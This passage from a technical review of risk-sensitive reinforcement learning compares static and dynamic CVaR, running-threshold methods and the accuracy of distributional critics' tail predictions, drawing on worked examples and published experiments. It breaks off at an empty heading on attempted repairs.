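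Liu and colleagues also report results for Pythia-2.8B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but they are weak independent confirmation. For the models trained at a single level on the safety task, all 20 Pythia-2.8B scores are exactly 0.05 higher than the Pythia-70M scores, and all 20 Llama scores are 0.11 or 0.12 higher. Separate training runs on models that differ a hundredfold in size would normally give much less regular differences.

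The scores also come from the kind of automatic model whose scores the training tries to raise. As a check, the researchers used a different language model, Gemma 4, to compare answers on the safety task. It picked the adjustable Pythia-70M's answers over the prompted original's in about 99% of cases. Models trained separately for each level won slightly more than half of their comparisons with the adjustable one.

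### Choosing among candidate answers

A closer counterpart to a fixed decision rule would leave the language model's weights unchanged. The model would write several answers, a distributional reward model would predict a range of scores for each, and a rule would select one. Suppose the predicted 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles are 3, 4 and 5 for answer A, and −2, 6 and 7 for answer B. Selecting the answer with the highest median gives B, while selecting the one with the highest 0.1 quantile gives A. An engineer could switch between these rules without retraining either model.

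The meaning of such a spread depends on the reward model's training data. Once an answer is complete, there is no later behaviour to predict, so the spread may instead reflect disagreement among the people who rated similar answers. Choosing by the low quantile would then favour answers that few people strongly dislike. This caution is sensible, but it doesn't protect against unlucky events in the world.

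A critic that scores unfinished answers word by word would be more like the critics in robots. It would predict the range of final scores from the words so far, so its predictions would depend on an assumption about how the model writes the rest. If the critic were trained on ordinary sampling but a cautious rule then chose every word, its predictions would be wrong in the same way as those of the agent that exits early. Choosing between finished answers avoids this problem, but the rule can't help if all the candidates are harmful.

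Liu and colleagues tested another method that keeps the weights fixed when the setting changes. It blends the scores that two models trained at neighbouring risk levels give to each possible next word. On the safety task, it scored 7.20 for the worst 20% of answers, against 8.54 for the adjustable model. Blending can't easily produce an answer that both models avoid. Suppose the cautious model gives probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to a safe, a balanced and an unsafe answer, and the other model gives 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. An equal blend of their scores gives the balanced answer a probability of only about 0.05 and splits the rest evenly between the other two.

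## Does choosing by CVaR at every step give the best CVaR overall?

The boat recalculated its CVaR at every step from the returns still to come. Its operator would presumably care about whole trips, for example how badly the worst fifth go. Choosing by CVaR at each step doesn't always give the best CVaR for the whole trip, even if the critic predicts every return distribution correctly.

### Static and dynamic CVaR

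*Static CVaR* applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode. The goal is to find the policy that maximises

CVaR_η(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where the policy may take account of everything that has happened so far. This protects against bad episodes. At η = 0.2, the quantity is the average return of the worst fifth of episodes.

*Dynamic CVaR* applies the measure again at every step:

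D(s, a) = CVaR_η(r + γ max D(s′, a′))

Here the maximum is over the next actions a′, and the CVaR is over the random reward r and next state s′. The value passed back from each state to the one before it is a single number that is already a CVaR. This protects against a bad next step wherever the agent is, including after a series of earlier bad steps.

Dynamic and static CVaR can differ a great deal. Suppose an episode has three steps, and each independently pays 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise. Dynamic CVaR at level 0.2 is 0, because it is calculated from only the worst fifth of outcomes at each step. All three steps pay 0 in only 0.8% of episodes. Static CVaR is the average return over the worst fifth of episodes, which is 1.44.

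Dynamic CVaR can also be too optimistic. Suppose that half the time the agent must take Risky, and otherwise it gets a sure −2. Risky's CVaR at 0.2 is also −2, so the dynamic CVaR is −2. But the worst fifth of episodes includes all the −10s, which occur in 5% of episodes, and averages −4. Lim and Malik cite both kinds of error as reasons to prefer the static measure, and add that the dynamic one is hard to interpret.

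### Why rewards already collected can matter

Suppose a coin toss pays the agent 0 or 10, and then it chooses between Safe and Risky. There is no discounting, and the aim is the best static CVaR at level 0.5. There are four possible plans:

| Choice after 0 | Choice after 10 | Static CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 4 |
| Risky | Risky | 3.8 |
| Safe | Risky | 3.6 |
| Risky | Safe | 4.6 |

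The best plan takes Risky after a 0 and Safe after a 10, although the options are the same in both cases. After a 0, the episode will be in the worst half whatever the agent does, so only the average return matters, and Risky has the higher average. After a 10, Safe brings the total to 14 and keeps the episode out of the worst half, while Risky could reduce the total to 0.

An agent that recalculates its CVaR after the toss won't follow this plan. At level 0.5, Risky scores 2.8 and Safe scores 4, so it takes Safe after either result and its static CVaR is 4 instead of 4.6. Static CVaR is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that the plan that is best at the start may not look best later, even if nothing unexpected has happened. To get 4.6, the agent has to commit to the plan in advance or remember what it has collected.

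### Two counterexamples

Choosing by CVaR at every step can fail to give the best overall CVaR even when the best plan doesn't depend on past rewards. Lim and Malik prove this for CVaR-greedy training targets, which correct the mistake made by the agent that exits early.

In one of their examples, the first step has a 0.7 probability of giving a reward of 1 and ending the episode. Otherwise it gives 0, and the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.05 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. At level 0.2, the worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so the stepwise rule selects the certain 0.05. Over the whole episode, the agent gets 0.05 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise, which gives a CVaR of 0.05.

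If the agent always took the gamble, it would end with 0 only when both steps went badly, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The worst fifth of episodes would then consist of 0.09 with a return of 0 and 0.11 with a return of 1:

CVaR = (0.09 × 0 + 0.11 × 1) / 0.2 = 0.55

The stepwise rule therefore gets less than a tenth of the best static CVaR. It does reach the dynamic optimum here, which is also 0.05.

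The stepwise rule can also miss the dynamic optimum. In another example, the agent chooses between a sure 0.05 and a path that pays 1 unless two events in a row go wrong, each with probability 0.3. The critic's predicted return for the path is 0 with probability 0.09 and 1 otherwise, so the path has a CVaR of 0.55 and the stepwise rule takes it. Dynamic CVaR gives a value of 0 to the state after the first bad event. The agent reaches that state with probability 0.3, so the whole path also has a dynamic value of 0, and the dynamic optimum is the sure 0.05.

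The difference comes from the training targets. Dynamic CVaR uses a single value that already emphasizes bad outcomes, while a distributional critic uses the full return distribution, including good outcomes. The stepwise rule therefore evaluates the current action by the whole remaining return, as static CVaR would, but it makes each later choice as if the episode had just begun.

### How much it matters in practice

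Lim and Malik measured the effect in a problem with four states, where the agent makes three choices in a row with a discount factor of 0.9. One action gives an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other gives 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Among policies that don't depend on past rewards, the best one always takes the higher-reward action when the CVaR level is above about 0.63, and always takes the steadier action when it is below about 0.62. At the third state, however, the stepwise rule switches to the steadier action when the level is below about 0.83.

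The rule is too cautious there because it doesn't account for good and bad luck cancelling out over several steps. Over three discounted steps, the higher-paying action's advantage in the mean is 2.71 times as large as over one step, but its extra standard deviation is only 1.57 times as large. At the third state only one step remains, so the rule's calculation includes none of this benefit. Lim and Malik's method, which keeps track of past rewards, did better than the stepwise rule at every level they tested.

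They also trained agents to decide when to exercise a put option, which pays more the further a share price has fallen. They used simulated prices fitted to ten large American shares in 2005–2015 for training, then tested the agents on simulated prices and on real ones from 2016–2019. The new method did better than the stepwise rule in both tests, especially at low CVaR levels. The real-price test had only ten episodes per share, so a CVaR at level 0.2 depends on the two worst episodes. However, the researchers averaged the results over ten shares and three training runs.

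Lim and Malik trained three kinds of agent on the Atari game Asterix with the IQN architecture, three times each. At level 0.25, the new method gave more tightly grouped returns than the other two and a better CVaR overall. The stepwise rule did worse than the risk-neutral agent in both the mean and the CVaR, whereas Dabney and colleagues had found that it improved Asterix scores. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Lim and Malik measured discounted returns, which depend mostly on the early part of the game, and stopped training after 30 million steps. They note that longer training might change the outcome.

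### Carrying a running threshold

Lim and Malik's method builds on a 2011 result by Bäuerle and Ott, who showed that an agent maximising static CVaR needs to remember only one number about the past. The result comes from a formula, also used in fine-tuning language models, that finds CVaR by searching for the best threshold, b. The *shortfall*, max(b − G, 0), is the amount by which the return G falls below b. For a fixed b, the best policy has the smallest expected shortfall, and the agent can find it step by step if it tracks how much more reward it needs to reach b. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same construction and notes that, once the starting threshold is set, choosing actions at random can't improve on the best deterministic policy.

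Lim and Malik's agent works as follows:

1. It chooses the first action by CVaR and sets b to that action's η quantile.
2. After each reward r, it replaces b with (b − r)/γ.
3. It then takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the new b.

In the coin-toss example, the right starting threshold is 8. After a 0, the agent still needs 8. Safe falls short by 4, while Risky's expected shortfall is 0.1 × 18 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, so the agent takes Risky. After a 10, the threshold is −2, so the agent can lose up to 2 without a shortfall. Safe has no shortfall, while Risky's expected shortfall is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the agent takes Safe. These choices make up the plan with a CVaR of 4.6.

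The threshold can make an agent take more risk or less. The agent chooses Risky when it still needs more than about 5.6 to reach the threshold, and Safe when it needs less. If it could lose 10 or more and still reach the threshold, both options have zero shortfall and the rule doesn't favor either. An engineer could break such ties by choosing the option with the higher mean.

Tracking the threshold means that the critic's weights can depend on the risk setting. During training, the algorithm stores the threshold b with each observed step and picks the next action in the target by expected shortfall below (b − r)/γ. A different CVaR level leads to different thresholds, which can change those next actions and therefore the weights. Stored thresholds also go out of date as the policy improves, which Lim and Malik list as an open problem.

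They also leave open whether training always converges to the right answer, and their counterexample with the late gamble shows how it could fail to. Suppose the agent currently takes the sure 0.05, so its 0.2 quantile is also 0.05. With a threshold of 0.05, the sure payment has no shortfall and the gamble has a shortfall of 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, so the agent keeps taking the sure payment. The threshold then stays at 0.05, and so does the CVaR. With a threshold of 1, the gamble's shortfall is 0.3 and the sure payment's is 0.95, so the agent gambles and gets 0.55. A method that alternates between updating the policy and updating the threshold can stop at the worse of these two answers.

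### Giving the critic the threshold

Lim and Malik's agent uses the threshold to choose actions, but its critic doesn't receive the threshold as an input. Suppose the agent had to take one more step between the coin toss and the choice. The return from that step would follow Risky's distribution after a 0 and Safe's after a 10, but the critic stores only one distribution for the step.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* removes this limit by making the threshold part of the state. (It uses a quantity called stock, which is the threshold with the opposite sign.) The critic then learns a separate return distribution for each combination of state and threshold. To find the best CVaR at a given level, one searches over starting thresholds for the one that maximises

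b − (1/η) × (smallest expected shortfall below b)

In the late-gamble example, this search compares 0.05 at b = 0.05 with 0.55 at b = 1 and picks the better. The paper proves that, with a fine enough grid of starting thresholds and enough planning, the search comes as close as desired to the best static CVaR.

The level η, which sets how cautious the agent is, appears only in this final search. Training uses the shortfall objective but not η, so one critic can serve every CVaR level. The engineer changes the level by giving the agent a different starting threshold. In this respect the critic resembles a network that takes the risk level as an input.

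The researchers also built a deep-learning version on top of QR-DQN. In Pong, they could direct a single trained network toward different final scores by changing its starting stock. This shows that a network can learn to use such an input, though the goal was to hit a target score, not to maximise CVaR.

Training on shortfall has a practical difficulty, which Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, address. In the 2011 formulation, the agent gets no feedback until the end of the episode, when it finds out how far it fell short. Their method gives it a modified reward at each step:

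max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0)

This is the amount by which the reward reduces what the agent still needs to reach the threshold. If it needs 8, a reward of 3 counts as 3, but a reward of 10 counts only as 8. If it can lose 2 and still reach the threshold, a loss of 10 counts as a loss of 8. With discounting, these amounts add up to what the agent needed at the start minus the final shortfall, so the best policy stays the same.

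The change also makes learning more reliable. Muni and colleagues prove that their update is a contraction for all bounded value functions. The older update's fixed point among bounded functions is 0 everywhere, which is uninformative. The new algorithm can also calculate the next threshold from any starting threshold, so it can use each observed step to update all thresholds at once.

They tested the method in a grid world where a robot pays 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater. One training run covered 5,000 thresholds, and from it they extracted policies for CVaR levels from 0.01 to 1. At low levels the policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral one, and the robot took a longer route with fewer crater entries. The experiments used tables of stored values, so they don't show whether the method works with neural networks. Its guarantee also weakens at low levels, since rounding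 the threshold can cost up to

γ × (grid spacing) / ((1 − γ)η)

in CVaR. With γ = 0.9, a spacing of 0.01 and η = 0.1, that is 0.9, which would be a large error if rewards were around 1.

In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) extend the approach to static spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. A mixture of the mean and CVaR is one example. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the function that replaces the threshold. They prove that the objective never gets worse from round to round, but not that it reaches the best value.

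Their trading experiment compares the stepwise rule with static methods. In this table, "threshold" is an existing method for static CVaR and "spectral" is their own, set to plain CVaR:

| Training level and method | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, stepwise | 0.82 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
| 0.5, threshold | 0.79 | 0.28 | −0.41 |
| 0.5, spectral | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.44 |
| 0.2, stepwise | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
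| 0.2, threshold | 0.64 | 0.24 | −0.27 |
| 0.2, spectral | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.21 |

At level 0.5, the stepwise rule reached only half the CVaR of the static methods, a gap much larger than the variation between training runs. At level 0.2, its CVaR matched or slightly exceeded theirs, but its mean was clearly lower. So the rule's theoretical flaw doesn't always reduce CVaR, perhaps because the static methods don't find their exact optimum either.

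In a simulated moon landing with wind, the results varied too much between runs to rank the methods. The agent with the best average CVaR at 0.2 had trained on an equal mixture of that CVaR and the mean. Moghimi and Ku think agents trained on CVaR alone learn poorly because they ignore their successful episodes.

### Tracking the risk level instead

One can also describe a static-CVaR agent as changing its risk level during the episode. Moghimi and Ku calculate the new level as the share of still-possible returns that fall below the running threshold, with a correction when some returns equal it. In the coin-toss example, the level starts at 0.5. If the toss gives 0, the level rises to 1, so the agent is risk-neutral and takes Risky. If it gives 10, the level falls to 0, so only the worst case counts and the agent takes Safe. The two later levels average 0.5, the starting level.

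*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), which trains networks to offset financial risks, cites a similar result from 2016 and notes that the sequence of levels is hard to derive. It compares the static agent, which commits to a plan in advance, with the dynamic agent, which stays consistent over time.

An algorithm can return the wrong policy if it gives the critic this risk level instead of the threshold, even though the level has the advantage of always lying between 0 and 1. Chow and colleagues proposed such an algorithm in 2015, and many later methods built on it. In 2023, Hau and colleagues found problems in which it fails this way. Godbout and Durand (2025) explain why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*.

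The algorithm uses the fact that CVaR at level η is the lowest average an imaginary opponent could cause by making bad outcomes more likely, without multiplying any probability by more than 1/η. At each step, the opponent changes the probabilities of the next states, and the agent's risk level in each next state is multiplied by the same factor as that state's probability. The agent may then choose a different action because of its new risk level.

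In the example from Hau and colleagues, the starting level is 0.5 and two next states are equally likely. The worst half of outcomes all come from the first state. To count only those outcomes, the opponent would have to double that state's probability, which would raise the risk level there to 1, where the policy would take a better action. The opponent therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, the level stays at 0.5, and the agent takes the worse action. The calculated value is higher than the policy's true CVaR. Godbout and Durand prove that such errors are always overestimates, so an algorithm that searches for the highest value may select a policy because its value is overestimated.

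They also prove that in some problems no single policy based on the state and current risk level is best for every starting level. In the same example, the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a risk level of 0.5, but each must take a different action there. They therefore recommend training separate policies for separate starting levels. The threshold methods don't have this problem, because the action with the smallest expected shortfall depends only on the state and the threshold.

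### Which measures work step by step

Marthe and colleagues determined which risk measures stepwise planning can optimise exactly when the agent doesn't remember past rewards. They considered undiscounted episodes of limited length, and measures that change smoothly with the return distribution. Only the mean, exponential utility, and measures that rank all policies in the same way as one of these qualify, even if the planner stores whole return distributions.

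The proof uses two requirements. The first is the independence axiom, which CVaR violates. The second is that adding the same sure amount to two options must not reverse the preference between them, which CVaR satisfies but most utility functions don't. For example, an agent that minimises its expected shortfall below a fixed total of 8 prefers Risky when it has collected 0 and Safe when it has collected 10, so it has to remember how much it has collected.

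Exponential utility meets both requirements because a reward r that the agent has already collected becomes a common factor:

E[e^(−c(r + G))] = e^(−cr) × E[e^(−cG)]

The factor e^(−cr) is the same for every action, so it can't change which one is best. With c = 0.1, the agent takes Safe after the coin toss whether it got 0 or 10, as it would under the best plan for the whole episode.

Discounting breaks this property. A return G that begins after t steps contributes γᵗG to the total, so the agent should judge it with cγᵗ instead of c. (Marthe and colleagues print the exponent with the opposite sign.) The agent should therefore become less cautious over time. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it should choose Safe over Risky if it meets the choice after eight steps, but Risky if it meets it after nine. An agent that keeps c fixed doesn't maximise the exponential utility of the whole discounted return.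 *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) studies the best policy that doesn't change over time, and notes that the discounted case has received relatively little research.

Keeping track of past rewards makes it possible to optimise many more objectives. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* proves that distributional dynamic programming can optimise any expected utility in undiscounted episodes of limited length if the state includes stock, a record of past rewards. With discounting, preferences must also stay the same when all amounts are multiplied by the discount factor γ. CVaR meets this condition because it shrinks by the same factor, but exponential utility does not.

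A utility function with a jump can cause another problem when episodes have no time limit. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the probability that its return is above 0, and it can either collect a reward of 1 now or wait. Waiting one more step never seems to lower that probability, because a discounted reward is still above 0. The agent may therefore wait forever and collect nothing.

### When caution at every step is what is wanted

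Some researchers choose dynamic CVaR deliberately. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for tasks where an agent must avoid catastrophic states, such as planning medical treatment or controlling unmanned helicopters. With dynamic CVaR, good outcomes elsewhere don't make up for a dangerous state.

The late-gamble example shows why this might matter in medicine. Suppose the first step is a treatment that cures 70% of patients, and the agent then chooses for those who are still ill. The static optimum takes the gamble because it improves the average outcome for the worst fifth of all patients who started treatment. A doctor may care more about the worst outcomes for the patient who is still ill, which would be a reason to prefer the sure 0.05.

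Dynamic CVaR is also simpler to use. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) points out that one fixed policy, with one action for each state, is best from every state, which is not true of static CVaR. The agent doesn't need a threshold or memory of past rewards.

The usual stepwise rule for distributional critics is just as simple but has its own, weaker justification. If the critic's predictions are correct, each action gives the best CVaR of the remaining return, given how the agent will behave later. That is a reasonable aim for an agent that can't commit to a plan, but it doesn't limit risk at every step as dynamic CVaR does. In the example where two events must go wrong in a row, the stepwise rule takes the risky path, even though a first bad event would leave the agent with a 30% chance of getting nothing. An engineer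 who wants to rule this out has to train the critic on dynamic CVaR, which puts the risk level into every training target.

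## Are the predicted bad outcomes accurate enough to choose by?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the critic predicts returns correctly, apart from its assumption about later behaviour. A trained critic also makes ordinary errors, which can lead a cautious agent to choose wrongly even when they don't affect a risk-neutral one. Suppose a critic predicts 4.6 for Risky at every quantile level. The mean is right, so a mean-greedy agent's choice is unaffected. But the predicted CVaR at level 0.2 is 4.6 instead of −2, so a cautious agent takes Risky too.

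### The right mean with the wrong tail

In their work on regularising quantiles, Zhang and colleagues change the spread of IQN's predictions without changing the mean. One version of their method adds this correction to the targets for level τ during training:

Δ(τ) = ε(2τ − 1)

The number ε sets the strength of the correction, which lowers the quantiles below the median and raises those above it by matching amounts, so the mean stays the same. But 2τ − 1 averages η − 1 over the levels from 0 to η, so CVaR at level η falls by ε(1 − η). With ε = 10, the predictions for Safe would range from −6 to 14. Their mean would still be 4, but CVaR at 0.2 would be −4. If the prediction for Risky stayed correct, with a CVaR of −2, the cautious rule would choose Risky.

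If both actions received the same correction, their CVaRs would fall equally and the choice wouldn't change. An error in the predicted spread therefore matters most when it differs between actions.

The average scores of a mean-greedy agent can't reveal such errors, as with the Atari results. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) shows a learned return distribution that had collapsed, although its mean was about as good as those of well-fitted distributions. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Groom, Darvariu and colleagues, 2026) compared critics' predictions with real returns in a robot manipulation task. The predictions of a critic called Value Flows were about three times as far from the real distributions as IQN's, yet agents trained with the two critics succeeded about equally often there, 57% and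 59% of the time. The distance also includes errors in the mean, so it doesn't measure errors in the spread alone.

CVaR is also more sensitive to errors than the mean. If the predicted quantiles are off by 0.5 on average, the mean is off by at most 0.5. But if the whole error lies in the worst tenth of the quantiles, CVaR at level 0.1 is off by 5. This is why Yoo and Woo protect their actor against errors in the critic.

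### Where the errors come from

Some errors remain even with unlimited data. Rowland and colleagues give an example with two states, where the reward is 2 in one and −1 in the other, and γ is 0.9. With two quantiles per state, quantile learning converges to a prediction that gives a return of 20 a probability of one half. The agent could only get 20 by staying in the better state forever, which has probability 0. The error persists because the upper quantile in that state is its own target, and 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. With 100 quantiles, one of them is still 20, but the distribution as a whole is very accurate.

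The same paper proves that, at the resting points of quantile learning, the average error of the quantiles is at most

(V_max − V_min) / (2m(1 − γ))

where m is the number of quantiles and V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest possible returns. For rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and m = 200, the limit is 50, a quarter of the whole range of returns. This is a worst case, and the limit is much lower if the environment soon becomes predictable. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) adds that extra quantiles may help more slowly when rewards have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are relatively common.

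These results are for tables of stored values, and a neural network adds its own errors. Yoo and Woo trained an IQN to output the quantiles of normal distributions. Even in this simple task with no later states, its predictions were off by 2.23 on average, probably because ordinary networks learn smooth patterns more easily than sharp ones. Giving the network sines and cosines of all its inputs cut the error to 0.06. Adding them only for the quantile level didn't help, because IQN already encodes the level with cosines.

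In most reinforcement learning, the targets are partly predictions, so an error in one state spreads to the states before it. Zhang and colleagues show this in a chain of four states. Only the last state gives a reward, drawn from an equal mixture of two bell curves centred on −2 and 2. At the start of the chain, IQN's predicted distribution had lost much of this spread. *Value Forcing* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in critics that use flow matching, a method that turns random noise into samples of the return step by step. Its remedy checks the predictions against the Bellman equation at every stage of this process, which made the predicted distributions more accurate.

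The policy also changes during training. When two actions have similar predicted means, the greedy choice can keep switching between them, as in the earlier example with tied actions. The critic may then learn a mixture of the two actions' return distributions, even if the final policy always takes the same action.

Finally, the agent has few examples of rare outcomes to learn from. An agent that tries Risky 20 times has a 12% chance of never getting the −10, and a critic that fits those 20 outcomes perfectly would then predict only 6s and 8s. The problem is worse further into the tail. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) uses a critic with 99 quantile levels, so the estimate for the worst 1% of outcomes depends on a single predicted number. According to *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026),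 researchers still know little about how much learned quantiles vary from one sample of experience to another.

### Chance and ignorance

*Aleatoric uncertainty* is chance in the environment, such as the one-in-ten probability of −10. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the network's limited experience, and more experience can reduce it. The spread of a distributional critic's predicted quantiles reflects both, although the critic is supposed to predict only aleatoric uncertainty. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), a system for automated driving, treats the learned return distribution as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

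Suppose a poorly trained network predicts 3, 5, 3 and 5 for Safe at four quantile levels. The variance of these predictions is 1, although Safe always returns 4. All of the spread comes from the network's errors, but its output doesn't distinguish this spread from real risk.

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by considering all the networks that would be plausible given the data. If yᵢ is a network's prediction at the i-th level, then

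total variance = E_levels[Var_networks(yᵢ)] + Var_levels(E_networks[yᵢ])

The first term measures ignorance by how much the networks' predictions differ, and the second measures chance by the spread that remains after averaging those predictions. In practice, the method uses two networks and estimates ignorance as half the mean squared difference between their predictions, and chance as the covariance of their predictions across levels.

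The method removes errors that differ between networks but not errors they share. If A predicts 3, 5, 3 and 5 for Safe and B predicts 3, 3, 5 and 5, the method correctly estimates ignorance as 1 and chance as 0. If both predict 3, 3, 5 and 5, it wrongly attributes the whole spread to chance. This mistake is hard to avoid, because two networks that keep their quantiles in order will always show positive covariance if both predict some spread.

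Clements and colleagues compared agents that penalised the raw variance of the quantiles with agents that used the covariance, in a small grid world with a cliff. A path along the edge had an average return of 4.8, but a 5% chance of falling off at each windy step. A safe path always returned 4. The agents that penalised the variance learned to take the safe path, but they took longer and fell more often during training than the agents that used the covariance.

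*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) applies a similar split to larger ensembles (groups of separately trained networks). Trying to measure ignorance can also make the tail estimates worse. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* tested adding random noise to the training of a quantile critic for costs, in order to sample plausible weights. The noise made the critic's CVaR estimates inaccurate and led to violations of the safety limits.

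### An audit of predicted trade-offs

In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) tested whether the risks that critics predict are real. The audit compares the top two actions in a state using the *excess Wasserstein gap*, which is the Wasserstein distance between their return distributions minus the difference between their means. For Safe and Risky, the gap is 3.4 − 0.6 = 2.8. If one action is better at every quantile level, the gap is 0 and every distortion risk measure ranks that action higher. A positive gap means that the critic predicts a trade-off, so a cautious rule and a risk-neutral one might choose different actions.

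Prasad saved the simulator at each chosen state, then restarted it 2,000 times for each of the two actions and recorded the returns. The audit refutes a predicted trade-off if it is larger than is plausible given these returns, at 95% confidence. It confirms a trade-off if the observed gap is larger than would arise from shuffling the returns randomly between the two actions. The shuffling is needed because even two identical actions show a small gap in a finite sample. A further correction limits false positives from testing many states.

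The main experiment covered 33 training runs on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Fifteen runs used QR-DQN, nine used C51 and nine used IQN. In all three, Prasad refuted between 40% and 95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs. The detailed results for C51 and IQN were:

| Critic and trade-offs tested | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| C51, strongest 2% | 81% refuted | 95% refuted | 57% refuted |
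| C51, all others | 10% refuted | 16% refuted | 5% refuted |
| IQN, strongest 2% | 64% refuted | 79% refuted | 40% refuted |
| IQN, all others | 7% refuted | 7% refuted | 8% refuted |

Most of the other predicted trade-offs were too small for the audit to prove wrong, so their low rates don't show that the predictions were right. The audit confirmed none of them in the 882 states tested for C51 and IQN. The predicted and real gaps were almost uncorrelated, and predictions of the same size assigned without regard to the real risks would have produced about the same pattern.

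The clearest errors came from Breakout states where the agent had already lost the ball. All 2,000 restarts gave exactly the same return for both actions, but QR-DQN predicted wide distributions with a gap of up to 0.44. A fifth of its strongest trade-offs in Breakout came from these states.

More training didn't make the predicted trade-offs more reliable. In Breakout, QR-DQN's score rose from 8.6 to 14.4 between 500,000 and 3 million steps, but the audit refuted 81% to 88% of the strongest trade-offs throughout. The errors also differed between training runs. Prasad found that other runs of the same game typically reproduced only about 4% of the predicted gap in the same state. If the gaps came from the game, the runs should have agreed much more closely.

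Prasad attributes the errors to a feature all three critics share: a network learns from its own predictions while the policy keeps changing. C51 doesn't have the fixed-point problem that Rowland and colleagues found in quantile learning, so that problem can't explain all the results. Selection makes the strongest predictions look especially bad, because picking the largest of many noisy estimates mostly picks large errors. A cautious rule depends most on these strongest predictions.

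A separate test used QR-DQN agents that other researchers had trained on full Atari games. In Breakout, Prasad refuted all 14 of the strongest trade-offs. In Seaquest, the predicted gaps were so small that Prasad could refute only 2 of 14. These agents had trained without random changes to their actions, so their predicted spread couldn't have come from chance in the game. Prasad therefore treats the result as a measure of the error, not as an independent replication.

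### Did the predictions lead to safer choices?

A critic can overestimate a trade-off and still identify the safer action. So Prasad also examined states with strong predicted trade-offs where the restarts showed a clear difference in CVaR between the two actions. The table gives the share of these states in which each rule chose the action with the better real CVaR at level 0.1, and the average CVaR lost compared with always choosing that action.

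| Critic and game | States | CVaR-greedy | Mean-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 27 | 81%, lost 0.20 | 44%, lost 1.36 |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 35 | 34%, lost 0.65 | 63%, lost 0.30 |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 27 | 52%, lost 0.20 | 48%, lost 0.26 |
| C51, Breakout | 17 | 65%, lost 0.45 | 71%, lost 0.10 |
| C51, Seaquest | 18 | 28%, lost 0.67 | 56%, lost 0.20 |
| C51, Asterix | 14 | 36%, lost 0.48 | 57%, lost 0.24 |

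With QR-DQN, the cautious rule was much safer than the mean rule in Breakout but much less safe in Seaquest. With IQN, the cautious rule also helped in Breakout, where it was right 79% of the time, compared with 42% for the mean rule. In Asterix, however, it was right only 47% of the time, compared with 73% for the mean rule. With C51, the cautious rule did worse than the mean rule in all three games.

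The samples are small. The 34% in Seaquest is 12 correct choices out of 35, and random guessing would do this badly about one time in 22. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance. But at CVaR level 0.25, QR-DQN chose correctly in Seaquest only about a quarter of the time, and guessing would do that badly less than once in a thousand tries.

The CVaR formula was the same in every game, so whether the cautious rule helped or harmed depended on the critic's predictions. Prasad found no way to tell in advance which would happen. Inaccurate predictions may be another reason the simulated boat collided more often at low CVaR levels, since a lower level relies more on the part of the distribution that is hardest to learn.

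### Where the predictions were right

Prasad also ran the audit on environments with known gambles, to check whether it was too strict to confirm anything. In a corridor where the agent could see the gambles, the audit confirmed 97% of the trade-offs. In a grid world built around risky choices, the critic underestimated the size of the gaps but ranked them almost correctly, and the correlation between predicted and real gaps was 0.92. When Prasad made the gambles much smaller, the audit still confirmed at least 96% of them.

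A distributional critic can learn real risks, including small ones, when they come from distinct gambles that it can observe. The MinAtar games are harder because the risk depends on many later events and actions. They also seem to contain few real trade-offs between the top two actions, so the audit mainly shows that critics predict trade-offs that don't exist. It is a weaker test of whether critics miss serious trade-offs, an error that could be more dangerous. Prasad also had no environment with known answers in which small risks depended on the rest of the game.

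Groom and colleagues provide more evidence that critics can learn tails under good conditions. In a small problem about when to replace a machine, IQN and C51 both found the policy with the best CVaR at level 0.1. In another task, where the best action depended on the 0.9 quantile, both chose correctly in every state. The researchers could draw repeated samples of the true targets in these tests, which isn't possible when a critic learns from ordinary experience.

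Their robot manipulation test also removed one difficulty by freezing the policy before training the critics. They then compared predictions with real returns for 1,578 state-action pairs. C51 was the most accurate, with a typical distance of 12.2, while IQN's was 16.7. These figures measure overall accuracy, so a critic can score well and still make its largest errors where a cautious rule would change the decision.

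### Attempted repairs

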